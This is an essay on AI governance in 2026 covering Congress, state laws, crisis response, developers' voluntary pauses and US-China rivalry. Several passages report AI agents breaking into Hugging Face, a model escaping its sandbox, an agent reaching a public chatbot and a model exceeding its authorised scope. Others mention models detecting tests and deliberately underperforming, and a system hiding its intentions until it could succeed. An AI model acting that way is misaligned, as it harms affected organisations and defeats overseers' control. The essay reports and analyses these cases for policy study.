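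Large coalitions are possible on some subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the cost of powering data centres. Agreeing on rules for frontier models is harder. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that members had not settled on which core ideas belonged in a law. Even among Democrats, there is disagreement about licensing, liability and taxes.

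### Riders, hearings and state law

Congress can also attach AI provisions to a bill that has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill. A president can then block them only by vetoing the whole bill. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law this way, after Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill.

The outgoing Congress may use the same route to restrict chip exports. In November, the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. But riders work best for short provisions that already have support in both parties. Republican leaders failed to get federal preemption of state AI laws into the previous defence bill, and a full system for auditing frontier models would be at least as hard to add.

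Committees can investigate without a new law or the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath. Democratic leaders on House committees have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies can refuse a request more easily than a subpoena, though even a subpoena is slow to enforce if a company fights it. Hearings can reveal what only developers know, although they can't set a safety standard.

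Proposals for federal preemption have meanwhile become narrower. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have barred new state duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

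On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing that ban with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. If she does, the states keep their influence, but Republicans and the industry lose the main thing they wanted from a federal law. Courts would also have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

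The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By then Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. Federal pressure can therefore discourage state regulation even when its legal basis is doubtful, but it can't give companies the single set of national rules they want.

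### Will there be a policy window?

A policy window is a short period when a problem, a proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. In early 2026, Leicht forecast one for AI. He expected deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could get better terms by waiting, then a brief opening once the new Congress took office. He thought it would close around late 2027, when presidential primary candidates would want to campaign on AI and be less interested in a compromise that settled the issue.

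Leicht correctly forecast that Congress would pass no broad AI law before the election. PYMNTS (2026) described even a bipartisan package from Lieu and Obernolte as something of a placeholder until the next Congress. But Leicht also expected little else in AI policy before the midterms apart from lawsuits over Trump's order against state laws. He did not foresee the June order on testing frontier models or the licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models. He later told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't be surprised if the midterms were fairly quiet on AI, but AI did get attention, mostly over data centres.

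Nobody can test the main prediction until 2027. Some early signs fit his view that members would no longer be content to do nothing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than financial markets expect, according to NDTV Profit. But some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

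Leicht's weakest assumption is that Trump would sign a bill. He reasoned that vetoing one backed by a rare consensus in Congress would hurt Vice President JD Vance, a likely candidate in 2028. That might be true of a bill with wide Republican support, but no such consensus exists yet, and Trump has continued to oppose binding rules.

The size of the Democratic majorities also complicates the forecast. Leicht was writing when majorities were thin and a few defectors could defeat a bill. Democrats can now lose some of their own votes in the House and still pass one, but they may be tempted to pass a bill that suits only their own party, which Trump could veto with little political damage. Trahan's rewrite may be an early example of such a bill.

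A broad law on frontier models therefore looks less likely than not to pass in 2027. The National Law Review gives the best odds to chip export controls and children's online safety, which have support in both parties. Even in a ten-month window from January to October, the time horizon would grow about threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one.

### The case for letting government react

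Dean Ball doubts that legislatures should try to get ahead of AI. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that in a democracy, the government is supposed to react to the people's impulses. People can bet their own money on a guess about the future, but he thinks officials need much more confidence before they impose one on millions of others.

Ball's main worry is path dependency, the way early choices narrow later ones. Companies and agencies organise themselves around the first rules, and interest groups learn to use them. For example, rules meant to stop AI from escaping human control might make it harder to publish open models. Those models could turn out to be a good protection against a few companies becoming too powerful, or a terrible idea. Ball says he doesn't know which, and that this is a reason to wait.

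The history of the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order supports him. The same threshold reappeared in SB 1047, SB 53, a Utah bill and then the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, by which time it already looked outdated. Ball would rather regulate companies according to their research and development spending, which they already track for tax purposes.

But waiting also creates path dependency. One comment in the European survey was that the market may settle into an unsafe state while governments wait, making it even harder to intervene later. Reacting works well when the first harm is small, visible and reversible, but badly if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe or if the decisive changes happen inside a company before anyone else hears of them.

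Ball accepts part of this. He favours early action on well-understood threats, such as computers that could break today's encryption, and on biosecurity and cybersecurity. He also supports transparency rules and whistleblower protection because they would help in almost any future. He and many supporters of regulation therefore disagree less about whether to legislate now than about whether to go beyond disclosure. On that question, he would still disagree with most of the bills in the table above.

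### Rules designed to change

Several kinds of law try to escape the Collingridge dilemma by making early rules easier to correct.

A legislature can set the aim and leave the details to an agency, which can hire specialists and revise a rule faster than Congress can pass one. The European Commission, for example, can adjust the 10^25 threshold without a new act of Parliament. The American draft of June 2026 would have given the government's AI testing centre a basis in statute and let it license private auditors, with fines of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. Ball expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs.

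Delegation can make a law more adaptable, but it can also make presidential elections matter more. If Congress leaves the thresholds and emergency powers to the commerce secretary, the president who appoints the secretary largely decides how strict the law is. One president could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power often and the next never.

Legislatures can also tie duties to what models can do. A duty would begin when a test detected a danger, so legislators would not have to guess when the danger will arrive. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished between frameworks that require safeguards once new evidence of risk appears and frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The second kind is stricter, because a lack of evidence delays the release instead of allowing it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated their own frameworks,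 most of them voluntary.

Rules that rely on testing AI models work only as well as the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. It is also hard to define what the rules cover. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems, and existing models can arguably do both. The ban might apply immediately or not for years, depending on how the criteria combine.

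Sunset clauses make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. They address Ball's worry because a bad rule ends without anyone having to repeal it. But opponents can also end a good rule by blocking the renewal vote, and the expiry date may fall under a hostile president or Congress. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends scheduled reviews for international standards. A scheduled review avoids this risk because the old rule stays in force until someone changes it, though officials can ignore a review more easily than a deadline.

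The June draft's freeze on state laws was also temporary, and its three-year limit may have made it look modest. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

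Fiefia prefers to let the states test different rules before Congress chooses among them. States also pass more AI laws than Congress does. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI bills that became law in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, objects that companies face conflicting duties. For example, some online safety rules require a service to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data it can collect to do so. The group estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption.

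State laws are also poor experiments in one respect, because a frontier developer usually sells the same model across the country. A safety plan that California requires affects users in Texas too, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. States can still learn how much a rule costs to follow and whether officials get useful reports.

The federal government can also stop a state from trying out a rule in the first place. Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It passed a Utah House committee unanimously. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator from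 his own party, with nearly 70 percent of the primary vote, and plans to bring the proposal back in 2027.

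## Does a crisis make governments act in time?

Congress can pass an emergency bill in weeks, though an ordinary one often takes years. Governments might therefore look incapable of regulating AI until shortly before they do it. Seth Herd (2026) makes this argument in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, comparing people who despair of government action on AI today to people in January 2020 who despaired of any response to COVID-19. Most people don't extrapolate trends, but they react once a danger is obvious, and public opinion can then change suddenly, even to panic.

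Herd also considers past inaction weak evidence, because AI posed hardly any danger until recently. He thinks that when Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to change that, the government acted "immediately and strongly, if capriciously".

Before COVID-19, governments already had health agencies, pandemic plans and emergency statutes, which the comparison leaves out. An existing law let the US health secretary declare a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. For AI, the United States has a small testing centre with no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

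The virus also threatened nearly everyone personally. One reader told Herd that hacking incidents matter little to most voters because they directly affect so few people. Herd conceded that AI might not become a leading issue, but he pointed out that voters' main concerns are very scattered. In the poll they were discussing, only 7 percent put immigration first, so AI could reach that level without winning over most of the country.

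### Four emergency laws

Four well-known American laws show how fast Congress can move after a shock.

| Law | Shock | President signed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Bank rescue | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| CARES Act | World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 16 |
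| Atomic Energy Act | Bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 1 August 1946 | 360 |

The first three were fast even compared with AI progress. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 30 percent in 45 days and nearly eightfold in 360 days.

But these counts make Congress look faster than it was, because they start when the danger was already plain to everyone. American officials announced the country's first COVID-19 case on 21 January 2020, 66 days before Trump signed the CARES Act. When he signed it, the United States had about 100,000 confirmed cases. The investment bank Bear Stearns had failed in March 2008, six months before Lehman.

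Congress moved quickly partly because officials had already done much of the work. The Justice Department had its anti-terrorism proposals ready eight days after the September 2001 attacks, and they included surveillance powers it had wanted for years. In April 2008, Treasury officials had written a bank rescue plan titled "Break the Glass". The CARES Act delivered much of its money through existing unemployment insurance and small-business lending programs.

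Having a plan ready did not guarantee a good law. Under one section of the Patriot Act, the government secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans. The section had an expiry date, but Congress kept renewing it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the collection went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress ended the programme that year.

The CARES Act got money out quickly but targeted it poorly. Many states' computers could not calculate benefits as a percentage of each worker's old wage, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which left most recipients with more than they had earned at work. The act also created a loan programme to keep small businesses from laying people off. The economist David Autor and colleagues later estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the programme's 2020 money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

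The bank rescue turned out better, largely because the law let officials change their plan. The Treasury had told Congress it would buy the banks' bad assets, but within two weeks of the signing it decided to buy shares in the banks instead. The banks repaid most of the money.

The slowest of the four laws shows how delay can help. The War Department had drafted a bill on atomic energy before the war ended, and its allies in Congress introduced it in October 1945. Many scientists thought the bill gave the military too much control and campaigned against it. Congress passed a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge. If Congress had acted in 45 days, it would probably have passed the War Department's version. But even a year of debate did not prevent a serious mistake. Few members knew about the wartime atomic agreements with Britain, and the new law cut off most of the cooperation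 Roosevelt had promised.

These examples suggest that a crisis makes leaders more likely to act, and that they then choose from plans that already exist. An election can therefore influence an emergency law years before the emergency, through the officials who decide what to draft.

All four are also cases in which Congress passed a law, so they can't show how often a crisis produces one. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Congress made it free to freeze one's credit file, but passed no general law on data security. The Equifax theft is more like the AI incidents of 2026 than the attacks of 2001 are, because its damage was hard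 to see and hardly anyone could trace a personal loss to it.

### Why leaders prepare too little

Even if prepared plans matter this much, American voters give leaders little reason to spend more on preparing, according to Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. They measured how the vote changed within each county as spending there changed, after allowing for national trends.

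Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was by far the better investment. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.1 percent. Because disasters cost so much more than the government spent on preparing for them, this small percentage came to $7.37 of damage avoided per extra dollar, within a single four-year election cycle. To count later cycles too, Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 percent a year and that defences wear out at 6 percent a year. Over four years these come to 17 and 26 percent, so

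value of $1 of preparedness = 7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

This is an average over past projects. The next project would probably be worth less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

On these figures, a president who spent $10 million on relief would gain about 370 votes. Spending it on preparedness instead would prevent $150 million of damage but gain no votes. In this period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

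Voters may prefer disaster prevention to relief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a study by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg, who surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. When people had to choose, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent relief. A majority wanted more spent on prevention even if it meant trade-offs such as higher taxes.

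Both findings can be true. Someone who favours flood defences may not know which politician paid for them or whether they worked, since nobody sees a flood that was prevented. Healy and Malhotra also found that only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, perhaps because voters notice a cheque. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness.

This is discouraging for AI, because voters receive no direct payment when the government tests a model. A president might get no credit for preventing an AI disaster, but might gain votes by letting one happen and then compensating the victims generously. Both parties' candidates face this incentive, so they probably differ less on preparation than their speeches suggest (a smaller d). Short argues that officials who invest in prevention needn't fear a backlash from voters, and Healy and Malhotra's results are consistent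 with that. But AI rules, unlike most flood defences, have organised opponents with money to spend on elections.

The response to COVID-19 fits this pattern. In 2020 the government sent most adults $1,200, with Trump's name printed on the paper cheques. In 2021 the Biden White House proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress provided only a small part of it.

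### The official response in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 were a small test of these ideas. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Other cases followed in which developers' systems had gone beyond what they were supposed to do. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. Within a day, at least 22 elected officials, most of them Democrats, responded by calling for legislation.

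| Date in 2026 | Official step | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Members of Congress ask why the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI models | No |
| 9 September | California's governor announces that he has signed two AI safety bills | Yes, developers covered by the laws |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| 15 October | The Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter | Only officials, who must write a report |
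| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish practices for handling AI incidents | No |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces a task force on the misuse of AI | It creates no new duties, but prosecutors can enforce existing law |
| 3 December | The companies agree dates for carrying out the accord | No |

As in the older cases, the quickest response came from people who had a text ready. California could act the day after Coxon's warning because its legislature had already passed the two bills. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up the new laws and to consider requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into their most advanced models.

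Trump reacted differently. On 14 September he called fears about AI "a hoax", but two weeks later he signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it is not legally binding.

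The accord has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, besides hiring outside auditors and convening board committees, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety and set minimum standards for its internal controls. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. But the companies only "aim" to convene the committees on time, and each hires its own auditor.

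The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal work on AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force's charter calls for recommendations under existing authorities, so the Force is not starting by seeking new laws. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting either. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system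 for developers to report breaches and other problems.

The Force has 120 days from 15 October to decide what role the government should play. That period ends on 12 February 2027, seven months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The practices published on 16 October are voluntary, but they fill a gap. They cover what the agencies call a "control incident", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The AI system is then the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The document also defines near-misses, according to National Law Review. Officials need such definitions to learn from small failures, since otherwise each company will decide for itself what counts. The Justice Department's task force, by contrast, is aimed mainly at foreign states, criminals and others who misuse AI, according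 to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. An agent that breaks into another company without anyone telling it to doesn't fit that description well.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) counts a government response as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, begins a formal regulatory review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Statements and preliminary consultations don't count. Liu wrote this test for robots, but it works just as well here. California's laws meet it, and the £500 million in Britain's November Budget probably does too. Apart from the investigations, none of the federal steps in the table meets it.

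By early December, 20 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, Congress had passed no law in response. It passed the Patriot Act in less than a third of that time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the break-in killed nobody and most Americans never noticed it. Public opinion had not changed abruptly either, unlike in March 2020. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A different pollster had found 57 percent in March, so concern may have grown.

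### Will smaller incidents come first?

Waiting for a crisis is reasonable only if the first serious harm is visible, people can tell what caused it, and society can recover from it. COVID-19 met all three conditions. Hospitals filled up, scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence by mid-January 2020, and most people survived. The first serious harm from AI might meet none of them. A developer could lose control of a model inside its own data centres without anyone outside knowing. Investigators might blame human hackers for a blackout that an AI system caused. And if an AI system helped somebody release a much deadlier virus, or permanently escaped human control, even an excellent law passed 45 days later would not help.

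The usual reply is that minor accidents are more common than catastrophes, so governments will probably get warnings first. A simple model shows what this reply depends on. Suppose that smaller incidents happen k times as often as catastrophes, and that each has a chance q of leading to adequate safeguards. Incidents that lead to safeguards then happen kq times as often as catastrophes, and

chance that safeguards come first = kq / (kq + 1)

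If there are 20 smaller incidents for every catastrophe, and governments have a 5 percent chance of responding adequately to each incident, safeguards arrive before a catastrophe half the time. That rises to 80 percent of the time if the chance of an adequate response is 20 percent, and falls to 17 percent if the chance is 1 percent. Frequent warnings therefore help little if a government ignores nearly all of them. These numbers are invented, and the model is too optimistic because it assumes that safeguards work as soon as somebody proposes them.

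The events of 2026 support the first half of the reply, since smaller incidents did come before any catastrophe. They also met the three conditions, though attribution depended on the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report it. A less cooperative company might have kept quiet, and outsiders might still be looking for a human culprit.

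The second half of the reply, that governments will learn from the warnings, has much less support so far. The strictest federal measure of the year, the June licence requirement on Mythos and Fable, came before the break-in and lasted 18 days. Officials imposed it in response to a danger they feared, whereas the break-in led to a voluntary accord. This fits Herd's description of a government that can act strongly but capriciously, and does not show that governments act more firmly as the evidence improves.

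The incidents have been more useful in getting people to write things down. Congress now has several bills on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, and the agencies have definitions they lacked in July. If a larger but recoverable disaster happened next year, members could draw on these texts instead of starting from nothing, much as the Treasury could in 2008. Trump would still have to sign whatever they passed, but it is harder for a president to veto a bill in the week after a disaster.

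Small incidents are also poor evidence about the danger from an AI system that hides its intentions. If a system understood that people would restrict it after a failed attempt to do harm, it might behave well until it could succeed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got caught, but an absence of further incidents would not prove that later models were safer.

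## Could the outcome be settled where voters have no say?

Frontier developers responded most firmly to the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI stopped training some of its models, and Anthropic postponed work on its next one. Voters had no part in these decisions. If companies make the decisive choices, or if rivalry with China determines them, elections matter less than candidates suggest (a low c or a low d). Someone in control of very capable AI might also stop elections from deciding who governs, in which case the model of p, d and c would no longer apply.

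### What developers decided for themselves

| 2026 | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate |
| February to June | Anthropic | Holds back Mythos |
| August | OpenAI | Pauses part of the training of its latest models |
| September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
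| November | Anthropic | Announces that it has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company explained the change partly by saying that governments had been slow to act on safety and that the US government was giving more priority to competitiveness. If that explanation is sincere, the 2024 election influenced a company policy that no official had ordered Anthropic to change.

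OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run risky tests. The company paused again in September after an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

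Between the two pauses, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training may have been less of a sacrifice than usual, since the chips could serve customers instead.

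Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to slow down enough for safety research to keep up, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

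1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised to match the first step. Elon Musk also backed the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about a takeoff inside a company.

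*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarises the second part, which Amodei published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

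The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. If each model has to wait w days before it can help build a better one, at most 365/w models can be built in succession each year. That is 26 for a wait of 14 days, six for 60 days and four for 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day rule would hardly restrict a company today, because nobody trains 26 new generations a year. The longer waits would matter much more in a fast takeoff. The effect of either depends on where a company draws the line between capability research and safety research, which Anthropic's rule exempts.

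OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which companies could raise as safety techniques improved. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure the gains from letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI thinks society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

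### Did fear of government cause the pauses?

In June, pressure from officials changed what Anthropic and OpenAI released. The autumn decisions are harder to explain this way, because President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, and a company that wanted to please him would have carried on. He answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

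The dates of the pauses fit the incidents better than they fit any threat from government, at least for OpenAI, which paused each time after one of its own systems had escaped. Developers did have other officials to worry about, since the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, several states had new laws, and Democrats looked likely to gain seats in Congress.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, and the midterm result can't have caused it either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, a week before the Democratic victory, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The victory might still have influenced how Amodei presented the delay.

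Tech Trenches is generally sceptical of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company also released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, though an index provider was adding them to its indexes at the same time, which forces some funds to buy. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

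So the companies seem to have made real choices without government orders, but it's unclear whether they could sustain them. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of hostile commentary, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that estimate, three or four such delays could cost a company its lead.

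A joint slowdown would solve this problem, but competitors who agree to limit development may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support, which a president can give or refuse. He also says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

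In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Companies can act much faster. But a single company can slow down for only weeks or months without losing too much, and the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would probably require a willing president or a law.

### Does competition with China leave a president any choice?

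Even a president who wanted to slow American AI might feel unable to. The argument is that whoever has the best AI could gain a lasting military advantage, and that China is close enough to take the lead if the United States holds back. On this view, no president could accept that, so every president will push ahead, whatever they promised voters.

Amodei made a version of this argument in February 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports his fear that if the United States and China were level, neither would be able to slow down for safety. He wanted export controls to give the United States a two-year lead, part of which it could use to work on safeguards. By November 2026 he was arguing for slowing down, even though he thought American developers were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

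A simple game shows why rivalry need not settle the matter. Suppose a president assigns these invented values to the possible outcomes: 4 for racing while China holds back, 3 for both countries holding back, 1 for both racing, and 0 for holding back while China races. Racing is then the better choice whatever China does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

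These numbers leave out the chance that a race ends with nobody in control of AI. If that outcome is worth 0 and the president puts its probability at q, racing while China holds back is worth 4 × (1 − q). A president who thinks q is 10 percent gets 3.6 and still prefers to race. One who thinks it is 40 percent gets 2.4 and would rather have restraint on both sides. The president's estimate of the danger can therefore change the choice. If China races, though, both presidents do better by racing too, so even the more worried one needs some assurance that China will hold back.

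That assumes a slowdown would hand China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. The essay estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following lets them train on the answers of American models (distillation), copy proven methods, and pick up ideas that leak out. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this help.

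How much of its lead over China the United States would keep depends on the type of slowdown. Suppose distillation and similar techniques move Chinese developers forward by about six months. If American developers kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI for research would shrink the US lead, though in ChinaTalk's view they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

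These estimates come from one essay. The scenario in which the United States gives up the least of its lead is also the less useful one for safety because, like the June order, it lets developers use an unreleased model to build the next one. Limits that would slow a takeoff would also reduce the lead. A president would have real room to slow down, but less than the first scenario suggests.

Chip exports are further evidence that rivalry with China does not dictate American policy. During 2025, Trump first tightened and then loosened the limits on Nvidia's sales to China, though the rivalry continued throughout. Opponents of the sales said they would help China catch up, while supporters said they would keep China dependent on American technology. Both camps wanted the United States to stay ahead, and the president could choose either policy.

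The race argument explains why no president has proposed stopping American development alone, but it is much less convincing when applied to export controls, safety tests or an offer to Beijing.

### What China says about losing control

Chinese officials have for years described losing control of AI as a risk. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. An official safety framework from September 2024 included the danger of AI escaping it, and a revised version a year later covered that danger in more detail. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

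Such statements show that a Chinese leader could justify restraint at home without contradicting the party's position. But they are easy to make, and they don't show that China would accept limits. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto.

Beijing may object less to a slowdown than to its terms. Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead because it combines a slowdown with tighter controls on chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that equal limits would appeal to China, because a country that is losing a race gains from an enforced tie. Nobody has tested this, since no American president has offered equal limits.

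On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The announcement was about communication, not limits on development. Still, Trump agreed to the talks less than two weeks after rejecting a slowdown at home, so a president who wants to win the race may see some value in cooperation.

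### How China decides without competitive elections

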